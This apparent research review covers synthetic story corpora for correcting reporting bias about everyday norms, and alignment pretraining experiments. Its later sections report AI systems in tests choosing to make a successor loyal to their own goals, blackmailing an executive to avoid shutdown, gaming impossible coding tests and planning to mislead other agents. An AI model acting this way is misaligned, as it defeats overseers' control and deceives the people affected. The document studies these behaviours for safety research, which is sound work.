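The fourth step is easier if the generator doesn't have to invent a plot. *Story Imprinting* (2026), a study of how stories affect AI assistants, used one prompt to produce a conversation between two people and a second to add narration around it. One experiment started from 140 everyday scenarios, such as planning a trip, and produced stories with no clear plot. With two prompts, a developer can keep the conversation the same and change only the narration, such as whether someone rinses a cup before leaving the office kitchen.

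The generator should also receive the human ratings of what is appropriate. Models generally predict these ratings well, and GPT-5 came closer to the average American rating than 97.8% of participants did. But Strimling and colleagues also found some large errors. On a scale from 0 to 9, GPT-4.5 predicted an average rating of 2.7 for reading in church, while the actual average was 6.4. A generator that made the same error might write a scene in which a churchgoer gets disapproving looks for opening a book.

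### How many stories to add

In the earlier example, people kept a norm 95% of the time, yet 250 of the 345 reports, or 72%, described violations. For those 250 to make up 5% of the documents about the norm, there must be 5,000 documents in total. The developer therefore has to add 4,655 in which people comply, or about 13.5 for each existing one. More generally:

documents to add per existing document = (v − t) / (t − s)

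Here v is the share of violations in the existing documents, t is the target and s is the share in the added ones. The answer is very sensitive to s:

| Violations in the added documents | Documents to add per existing one |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13.5 |
| 1% | 16.9 |
| 2.1% | 23.3 |
| 4% | 67.5 |
| 5% | No number is enough |

The third row uses a rate measured in *SCENE* (2026), which tested whether models pick up the norms of a group chat. The researchers scripted some characters to follow the norm, but in 2.1% of episodes one of them broke it anyway. Unintended violations at that rate would increase the amount of text needed by almost three-quarters.

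The target rate matters just as much. If people actually break the norm 20% of the time, adding 2.6 documents is enough. If a developer wrongly aims for 5% and adds 13.5, the odds of a violation go from about 10 times too high to nearly 5 times too low.

Because a model trains on words, the developer should compare word counts as well as the case counts used in the formula. A long forum post about one unpaid bill may contain more text than ten short scenes in which people pay.

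Generating this much text costs little. Nadăș, Dioșan and colleagues (2026) generated three million short fables with a small open model for $406 in *TF1-EN-3M*. At that price, correcting a million existing documents about one norm would cost about $1,800, not counting any checking.

### Why some characters should break the norm

Adding only compliant documents can produce the right compliance rate when the existing text already contains plenty of violations. But when people rarely write about a norm, the added text is nearly all the model's evidence. If everyone in it complies, the model wrongly learns that violations never happen.

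Stories in which everyone follows a norm lack evidence that the norm exists. If every customer in a set of restaurant stories sits down and pays, the stories don't show that paying is an obligation while sitting is only a habit. They would show the difference if nobody minded when one customer ate standing up, but the waiter ran after another who left without paying.

The developer can make room for such scenes by giving the existing accounts of violations less weight. If each of the 250 counts for a tenth as much as before, the developer can reach the 5% target by adding 1,900 documents, 4% of which contain a violation. That is only 5.5 added documents per existing one. About three-quarters of the violations in the mixture then come from scenes in which the developer has chosen what happens next.

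*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) offers a useful set of variants for these scenes, although its researchers used them to test models, not to train them. They had GPT-4o write stories of about 100 words in which a person:

- keeps a norm and nobody comments;
- keeps it and bystanders praise them;
- breaks it and nobody objects;
- breaks it and somebody objects, for instance with gentle advice;
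- breaks it, and a bystander rebukes both the offender and the people who said nothing.

These variants shouldn't be equally common in a training corpus. Most compliance isn't praised, and many violations draw no objection. *Beyond Right and Wrong* found that models expect onlookers to act more often than people do, so a generator without guidance on frequency would probably write too many confrontations. The paper also notes that doing nothing is the most common response in most social situations. But if nobody in the corpus ever objected, the model would learn nothing about the norm from the violations, so the generator also needs reference data on how often people react. The diary studies of everyday violations are a possible source.

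### What existing corpora were built for

Several teams have generated large collections of stories for other purposes. Besides the fables in TF1-EN-3M, there are the Social Stories in *SS-GEN* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2024), which explain everyday situations to autistic children. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) presents varied stories in simple language for research on small models.

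| Corpus | Purpose | Method | Size | Quality checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF1-EN-3M | Fables with explicit morals | Prompts with six slots and 100 options for each | 3 million | Model judges, keyword scan, duplicate check |
| SS-GEN | Explaining expected behaviour | Themes, then titles, then stories, based on 179 expert examples | 5,085 | Similarity limit, screening by hand |
| SimpleStories | Training small models that are easy to study | Prompts that set topic, theme, style and opening letter | About 2 million each in English and Japanese | Measures of repetition, model judges |

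The six slots in TF1-EN-3M are the character, trait, setting, conflict, resolution and moral, so every fable has to contain a conflict. In a sample of 5,000 fables, the word "steal" appeared 67 times per 1,000 fables. Nadăș and colleagues read the fables flagged by their keyword scan and found that characters who steal or deceive always face consequences. This makes the injunctive norm clear but misrepresents how often thieves get caught.

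Two of the corpus's checks would need improvement before reuse. The three language models used as judges ranked the ten candidate generators in much the same order as a fourth model did, but they hardly agreed about individual fables (kappa of 0.00 to 0.21), so general quality scores are a poor filter for single stories. A question such as "Did the customer pay?" should produce more agreement, but that needs testing by hand.

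The duplicate check compared 440 fables and gave an average word overlap of 0.0007, on a scale where 1 means identical vocabulary. That can't be right, because two fables of this length would score about 0.003 if they shared only one word, and all of them presumably contain "the". The sample was also too small to detect near-copies. Even if every fable had ten near-copies among the three million, 440 random fables would contain only about 0.3 matching pairs on average.

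SS-GEN is closer to what a corpus of ordinary conduct needs, because its stories are written for readers who may not infer what others leave unsaid. The generator produced themes, then titles for each theme, then the stories. Feng and colleagues kept a new theme or title only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing one was below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. After screening and editing by hand, they considered only 74.3% of the data valid, so a developer should expect to generate about a third more than the final corpus requires. The stories show expected behaviour in a positive tone, but they were not designed to reflect how often children behave that way.

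SimpleStories is a response to TinyStories, an earlier corpus for testing how small a model can be and still write coherent English. Eldan and Li (2023) found that plain requests for children's stories gave very repetitive results, so for TinyStories they required each story to include a random verb, noun and adjective from a list of about 1,500 words, along with random features such as a plot twist or a bad ending. Even so, 59% of the stories contained "once upon a time". In SimpleStories, where the prompt also fixed the first letter and part of speech of the opening word, the most common four-word phrase was "took a deep breath", which appeared in 7.5% of the stories.

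However, the finished stories did not always reflect their prompts. When Finke and colleagues had a model read 200 stories and choose the original settings from a list, it identified the topic 49% of the time but the theme only 22.5% and the style 14.5%. They treat these figures as lower bounds because they did not try to maximize the model's accuracy. Even so, including a customer's payment in the plan does not guarantee that it will appear in the story.

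No published corpus appears to have been built to correct how often people are reported to keep norms. The closest is probably *NormDial* (2023), a bilingual set of synthetic conversations in which people keep or break social norms, but it was built to help model both kinds of behaviour, not to match their real frequencies. Developers have also generated stories about well-behaved AI systems to change how assistants act.

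*Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) used the American children's comic *Goofus & Gallant* as training data. The comic is a notable collection of stories about ordinary conduct written by people. Gallant behaves properly in everyday situations and Goofus improperly. This makes the comic good material for teaching a model to distinguish proper from improper behaviour, but how often each appears depends on the comic's format rather than on how often people behave that way.

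### Does the generator share the bias?

A generator has learned from the same text that the corpus is meant to correct. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, provide some evidence of how this affects its fiction. They cut off 3,353 human stories at four points, from 40% to 90% of the way through, and had four versions of the open model OLMo 32B continue them. One was the base model and the others had been through one, two or three stages of post-training. The researchers then compared the continuations with what the authors had written, using three kinds of measure:

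- For changes of topic, they represented each sentence as a list of numbers and measured the distance from each sentence to the next. Dividing the standard deviation of these distances by their average gives a low score to a story that moves in even steps.
- For emotion, a classifier gave each sentence one label, such as anger or curiosity, and the researchers grouped the labels into families.
- For style, they measured how much the stories differed from one another, with human stories set to 1.

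The table shows the results for the largest group, 3,023 stories from the *New Yorker*.

| Measure | Human authors | Base model | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic changes | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variety of style | 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

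The base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the human authors. Li and colleagues suggest that emotional genres are over-represented in web text, which would be a form of reporting bias. Post-training then overcorrected. They describe the final model as further from human writing than the base model on all of these emotions, but on conflict it was closer in percentage points, at 12.5 below the human authors compared with the base model's 27 above. Emotional intensity also fell between the base and post-trained versions of three other models, so the direction of the change is probably not specific to OLMo.

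Human fiction is the wrong target for a corpus of ordinary conduct. People are unlikely to spend a fifth of their day in conflict, so the calm, post-trained model may be closer to real life than the *New Yorker*. A sentence about conflict also need not involve a broken norm, since two people can quarrel while both behave properly. The study does show that the choice of generator can change the amount of conflict sixfold, and that the calmer version writes with much less variety.

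Models may also follow norms more closely than people do when they aren't asked for fiction. *CultureForest* (2026) found that models' open-ended answers about cultural situations generally violated the relevant norm less than 1% of the time, even for norms that people may sometimes break. A developer can test whether a generator tends to follow or break a norm by giving it neutral openings, such as "Two people finished their meal", with no instruction about the norm, and counting how often the continuations do each.

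### Plots, sermons and sameness

Asking for a story tends to reintroduce norm violations. *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (2020) notes that stories contain antagonists who often violate norms. The person named in the plan may pay for lunch as instructed while somebody at the next table steals a handbag, so the check in the fifth step has to cover every character. Asking for a scene instead of a story helps, as does supplying a difficulty that involves no wrongdoing, such as a missed train or a broken boiler.

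Generated stories that avoid wrongdoing may moralize instead. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,272 human stories with stories that five recent models wrote from similar premises. The narrator explained the theme in 77% of the models' stories and 52% of the human ones. Protagonists were morally ambivalent in 38% of the models' stories and 59% of the human ones. In a corpus about norms, a narrator who explains the theme might add that Dana felt proud of paying, which makes an ordinary act look like an achievement.

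Polishing the sentences is unlikely to solve this. When Russell and colleagues had a model rewrite the clichés and other stylistic flaws in 278 stories, a classifier based on narrative choices could still distinguish them from human stories almost as well as before. The instructions therefore need to change before the text is generated. SS-GEN sets a measurable rule of at least two sentences that describe a situation for every one that guides behaviour. GPT-4o met this rule in only 59 of 100 test stories, so stories have to be checked against it. *CraftAlign* (2026) instead automatically scores a story on 304 features of style and narrative and uses the result to guide a revision of the whole story.

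The easiest failure to detect is that the stories are too similar. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models, using five versions of the request "Write a story." Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. Half contained a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias. These words were rare in published novels and in the training data that the researchers could inspect. A developer should count the names, places and jobs in the generated text and compare them with the lists used in the third step, because a model trained mostly on stories about honest lighthouse keepers gets little evidence about how shoppers behave.

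Generated stories need varied plots as well as varied names and places. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) describes 11,800 stories that GPT-4o-mini wrote for 236 countries. The stories included national symbols, but most had the same plot, in which someone who lives in or returns to a small town settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition. *Echoes in AI* (2025) points out that measures of vocabulary miss this kind of repetition. Whoever reads the sample by hand should therefore summarize each text in one line and count how many summaries are the same.

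## What training on synthetic good conduct changes

No published study appears to have trained a model on stories of people keeping everyday norms and then checked whether it estimates more accurately how often people keep them. The closest experiments mostly use documents about AI systems behaving well, and they mostly test what the model itself would do. They show whether a small amount of invented text changes a model, how long the change lasts and how far it spreads. They show much less about how well a model estimates the frequency of behavior, since only one of the studies below asked a model what share of people behave in a certain way.

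These experiments address a problem closely related to reporting bias. Novelists, film-makers and safety researchers have good reasons to describe AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off, but little reason to describe one that did its job. A model trained on their work might learn to predict that AI systems behave badly, and then behave badly itself when told that it is an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against what people intend.

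### One per cent of the training text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by training four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion more in midtraining. One model trained on ordinary text. For another, they filtered out most documents that discussed AI, which removed about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved well for one model and badly for the other. These documents took the form of research papers, news articles, lectures, science fiction and film plots.

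The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind describing similar situations. They generated none for the other 1,503, which came from textbook material. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column gives the results on the 2,671 questions after all four models had gone through identical post-training, with a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

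| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Withheld questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had hardly ever encountered an AI system facing a serious choice. But many of the added documents describe an AI that considers the wrong action and rejects it.

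Choosing at random would score 50% on this test, so the first model's 45% shows little inclination either way, and the bad documents could not make its choices look much more random. The documents had a clearer effect when the researchers added them only in a short extra stage at the end of training. That model chose the misaligned action 74% of the time.

The third row is also odd because the model trained on bad examples throughout behaved better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues think that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for post-training to target. When the bad examples came only in midtraining or later, the model still chose badly 42% to 43% of the time after post-training. A model's final behavior therefore depends on when it sees the examples as well as on what they show.

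Good examples can also work when added late. Before post-training, adding them only in the extra final stage reduced misaligned choices to 1%, with less than a tenth as much synthetic text. However, synthetic documents made up half of that stage, so they were much more concentrated. After post-training without a system prompt, the rate of misaligned choices was 13% when good examples were added throughout, 24% when added only in midtraining and 15% when added only in the final stage.

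The treatment modestly lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability, from 49% to between 45% and 47%. The drop was larger on one test of simple science questions, where the score fell from 85% to 74% when the documents were present throughout training. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. OLMo-2 7B, another open model of similar size, was trained without any of these documents and chose the misaligned action 8% of the time with the same prompt. Conventional training can therefore reach a similar score, at least on this test.

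### Why fiction did less, and when it did more

Tice and colleagues also tried two collections of stories. One contained 5,219 public-domain works rewritten to include a helpful AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The other contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous being identified only by a special marker, to test whether a model told to play that being would behave well. Hyperstition, a team that curates stories about well-behaved AI, supplied stories for some of the midtraining experiments.

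Both collections reduced misaligned choices much less than the targeted documents did, even though the rewritten works contained more text (about 880 million tokens, versus about 500 million). But the rewritten works averaged nearly 170,000 tokens each, and most of that text was about scenery, plot and other characters. The targeted documents were also much closer to the test questions, which may explain most of the difference.

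Training on fiction worked better at Anthropic, which develops Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Claude on invented documents about its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AI characters who live up to it. Control versions had the same later training on conversations, but without the documents and stories. One test puts the model in charge of a company's email, where it learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Training on the largest set of documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

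Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with the documents alone. None of the stories was about blackmail, and many described difficult conversations with users. They averaged about 2,500 tokens and narrated the character's reasons and feelings as well as the action. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that including the reasons and feelings matters, but they did not compare these stories with plainer ones, and they say that any stories about kind, ethical AI might work.

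The study's best evidence that reasons matter comes from training on conversations. About 10,000 examples showed an assistant resisting temptations much like those in the tests, but training on them reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the assistant advised a user facing a dilemma, worked about as well, even though it resembled the tests far less.

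After training on the constitution, the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so they had learned some facts about Claude without fully applying them to themselves. This gap would matter less for knowledge about people, because a question about what customers do is already about somebody else.

### How far the change spreads

A fair objection is that Tice and colleagues' tests resemble their training text. Even the withheld questions cover similar risks in the same two-option format, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets. The models also differed little on broad personality traits such as extraversion, which suggests the documents had a fairly narrow effect.

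OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the objection directly. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good examples, another on the same number of bad examples, and a third on neither. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks to teach all three to reason, with no safety training.

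On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones behaved about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the third copy. When the models acted as agents, for instance by writing code to pass impossible tests, the three were indistinguishable on average.

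Training on bad examples improved the model's conversations about as much as training on good examples did, so the gain may have come from making the topic of AI safety more prominent, whatever the documents showed AI systems doing. Without the copy trained on bad examples as a control, training on good examples would have looked like a success. OpenAI also warns that such training might make models better at recognising tests instead of making them behave better.

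OpenAI's result seems to conflict with Anthropic's, but the studies differed. Kutasov and colleagues used their own documents, which explained the principles behind good conduct, and then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI used only about 340 million tokens of one kind of scenario, and its later training did not reinforce good conduct. Together, the results suggest that synthetic documents can have lasting effects when later training supports them, but that a large set of good examples won't necessarily do so.

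The other objection to Tice and colleagues' study is that its models are small. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) partly answer this in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, where the benefit grew with model size. They inserted short first-person comments, averaging 53 tokens, into about 10% of ordinary web documents instead of writing new stories. Half of these documents by volume were harmful and half harmless. A language model wrote each comment by judging the preceding text against a constitution. The control models were trained without comments, with harmful text removed, or with the same comments only in midtraining. All the models then had the same post-training.

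On moral dilemmas the training never targeted, the largest model trained with comments from the start chose the risky action about 18 percentage points less often than the one trained without them. The gap was only about 2 points for a smaller model trained on a fifth as much text. Comments added only in midtraining did not help on the dilemmas, although they did make the model resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers.

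The benefit on the dilemmas also depended on post-training in which the assistant wrote in the same reflective style as the comments. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened the good behaviour of every model, but mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples restored most of it. In tests on smaller models, third-person comments and plain summaries did little to help the models follow the constitution. A model may therefore learn about the behaviour a text describes without adopting that behaviour itself.

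Even the larger model in that study had only 3 billion parameters, so the trend is encouraging but limited evidence about much larger models. OpenAI's weaker results came from a more capable model, but also from a different method.

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied concern for animals because developers rarely train models on it, which makes the effect of new data easier to see. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on fewer than 3,000 invented reports, many of which stated that AI systems naturally develop empathy for animals. They trained a comparison model on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. On 26 questions that required reasoning about animals' welfare, such as how to relocate urban foxes, the model trained on reports scored 77% and the comparison model scored 40%.

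The first model learned from about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using reports rather than conversations. The advantage also disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated questions and answers, when the scores were 52.2% and 51.7%. Some of the effect of the data's content, as opposed to its form, did survive such training. In a separate comparison, a model trained on reports about animals still scored 56% after 5,000 unrelated examples, compared with 45% for one trained on similar reports about urban density.

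The reports about animals also made the model more compassionate towards people, even though they never mentioned people. The reports did not significantly change its scores for seeking power or accepting correction. The spillover to people is welcome here, but similar spillover would be a problem in a correction meant to change only one belief.

### Changing a model's picture of people

The documents in all of these studies describe AI systems. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) comes closer to correcting a picture of human conduct, because its documents describe the people who use AI assistants. Its four generated collections attribute different motives to users doing the same things. The table shows how each collection describes a researcher who asks an assistant to survey a field.

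| Collection | Main motive of users | Why the researcher wants the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | Helping others | To make findings accessible to the public |
| Self-advancing | Pursuing their own goals legitimately | To build expertise and a career |
| Task-focused | Getting the task done | To have a finished survey |
| Antisocial | Exploiting others | To hide contrary evidence and mislead funders |

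Kumar and colleagues matched their training documents unusually carefully. They started from 1,625 combinations of field, role and task, based on published reports of how people use AI. A language model first wrote an outline with a blank for the person's motive, then four versions of the document, one per motive, with the same genre, names, city and date. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on each collection of 12,358 documents (about 11 million words in total).

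The documents present the motive as an established finding about most users, so this study does address beliefs about how common the motive is. In one test, the models divided 100 percentage points among the possible motives behind ordinary requests. Their estimates moved towards whichever motive their documents had described as most common. The differences remained when a message told the models that their training had included something false and asked what they really believed.

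When antisocial documents made up only 1% of the fine-tuning text and ordinary web text made up the rest, the models endorsed claims that users are mainly exploitative 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone. The models had evidently learned a general claim that the documents stated outright, rather than just counting examples, since 99% of the text was about other things.

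But the study could not show that the estimates became more accurate, because the instructions for the documents called a motive "predominant" without giving a percentage, and nobody knows the true shares. Kumar and colleagues made the four pictures extreme so that any effect would be visible. When they put similar questions to five leading models without this training, all five gave legitimate self-advancement as the most common motive, which is at least more plausible than a world where most people are selfless or most are dishonest.

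### From beliefs about people to treatment of people

The new beliefs affected the models' behavior. In a trust game, a model starts with $10 and decides how much to send to another player. The amount sent triples, and the other player may return some of it. After seeing records of ten exchanges in which the other player had treated people fairly, antisocial models sent $7.30 to a person but only $3.70 to someone described as a user of AI assistants. Prosocial models sent about $8.60 to each.

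When the records showed ten exploitative exchanges, antisocial models sent a person 8 cents. They sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record set the amount returned, so the low amount was specific to people. Prosocial models sent the exploitative person $4.30 after ten such exchanges, although they sent nothing after only three. This looks like overcorrection, since a model that predicts good conduct from people in general may give too little weight to evidence about a particular person.

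The antisocial models also attributed bad intentions to the user in 78% of benign requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. They gave slightly less help with benign requests than the original model did but more help with malicious ones, so this suspicion did not make them safer.

In another experiment, five models shared a simulated lake whose fish stock doubled every month up to a limit of 100 tons. If each took 10 tons a month, the fish would last indefinitely. Groups of the original model kept the fish from running out for the full 12 months. When the researchers replaced one member with an antisocial model, none of 15 groups lasted the year, and in every run the antisocial model planned to mislead the others. With a prosocial replacement, 14 of 15 groups lasted.

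Groups made up only of prosocial models, however, did worse than the original, with only 6 of 15 lasting the year. Expecting others to behave well was evidently not enough to manage the fish well, and fine-tuning may have damaged other abilities that the task requires. In a replication with another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, all 15 prosocial groups ran out of fish, though the original model also failed in two of five runs. Fine-tuning changed the beliefs of both models in much the same way.

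Several controls help identify the cause. Training on antisocial documents rewritten to say little about how assistants behave had similar effects on beliefs and on the fishery. Training on Tice and colleagues' documents about badly behaved AI did not, and those models endorsed the claims about exploitative users only 8% of the time. Training on sad stories in which nobody was at fault, such as a late frost ruining a vineyard, did not make models suspicious of users either. How the documents describe people therefore seems to matter, beyond their gloomy tone or mention of misbehaving machines.

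Antisocial training also lowered the models' trust in people generally, not only in users of AI, and made them rate the world as less good and less safe. A corpus intended to correct beliefs about shoplifting might similarly change beliefs about neighbours or colleagues, which may already have been accurate.

### Would a capable model believe invented documents?

Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that a more capable model might recognise their documents as synthetic and disregard them, or even act against them. This concern is reasonable because some of their reports cite research findings that a language model made up, and a model that knows the real literature might notice that the studies don't exist.

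They give two replies. The first is that obviously synthetic text, including their own, still influences models. The second is that a model trained to predict text may imitate what a model with this training would do, whether or not it believes the documents. If other sources say that such training makes models compassionate, the model would naturally predict compassionate behavior. The second reply works better for conduct than for facts. A model could act kindly because it expects models like itself to be kind, but that would give it no reason to change its estimate of how many people pay for their meals.

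Kumar and colleagues warned the models that part of their training was false, and this did not erase the differences, which is some evidence about beliefs. They also cite work in which models adopted claims that the training documents marked as false. But a general warning in a prompt is a weaker test than a model discovering for itself that a particular study never existed. The models in these experiments are also less capable than the best current ones, so the objection remains open for highly capable models, where it applies most.

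Stories avoid part of the honesty problem, because a story about a customer who pays makes no false claim about a real customer. Anthropic's stories about AI were clearly fictional and still improved behaviour, so a model can learn from a story without mistaking it for a report. If a developer uses a survey or a count to set the share of customers who pay across all the stories, the collection also accurately shows how common paying is. Inventing that share is a more serious honesty problem than inventing the customers.

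### What follows for stories about ordinary people

These results make it plausible that a small amount of synthetic text could change what a model expects of people, but they give much less reason to think that ordinary scenes would teach it the right percentage. Kumar and colleagues' documents stated what most users want, whereas a scene in which Dana pays and runs for the bus describes only what one customer did. When Plečko and colleagues fine-tuned models on stories containing facts at their true rates, the models did not reliably learn to state those rates.

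A developer could therefore combine the scenes with documents that state real rates, such as an article reporting that observers saw 70% of shoppers return their trolleys. The article would supply the number, and the scenes would show what returning a trolley looks like in different circumstances. Using real findings would also address the worry about fabricated research. No one has tested whether the combination works better than the article alone.

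Some advice from studies of AI conduct may not carry over to a corpus meant to show how unremarkable honesty is. Kutasov and colleagues found that explaining the reasons for good behaviour helps a model behave well, and Tice and colleagues' successful documents often show an AI rejecting a temptation. In a scene about lunch, either one would imply that dishonesty might have been expected, as saying that a banker "hasn't been to prison yet" does in Grice's example. Such a corpus should therefore rarely include explanations of honesty or rejected temptations, though a corpus meant to teach a model to be honest can use them freely.

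Developers should also check the model's own conduct. Kumar and colleagues' antisocial models both expected exploitation and practised it, and the control with few descriptions of assistants shows that this did not require bad examples of AI. An accurate corpus in which 30% of shoppers abandon their trolleys might also make a model slightly more tolerant of abandoning them. Developers would need to ask separately what shoppers do, what they should do and what the model would do in their place.

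The most informative experiment would train copies of one model on three versions of a story collection, matched for length, shops, characters and genres, in which 50%, 70% and 90% of shoppers return their trolleys. Each copy would then estimate how many shoppers do so. Estimates near 50%, 70% and 90% would show that the copies had learned a frequency from the stories, whereas if all three estimated that nearly everyone returns a trolley, they would have learned only that returning one is good. Repeating the test after ordinary post-training, with and without some of the stories mixed in, would show whether the correction lasts and whether the added stories preserve it, as occasional reminders did for Minder and colleagues' safety examples.
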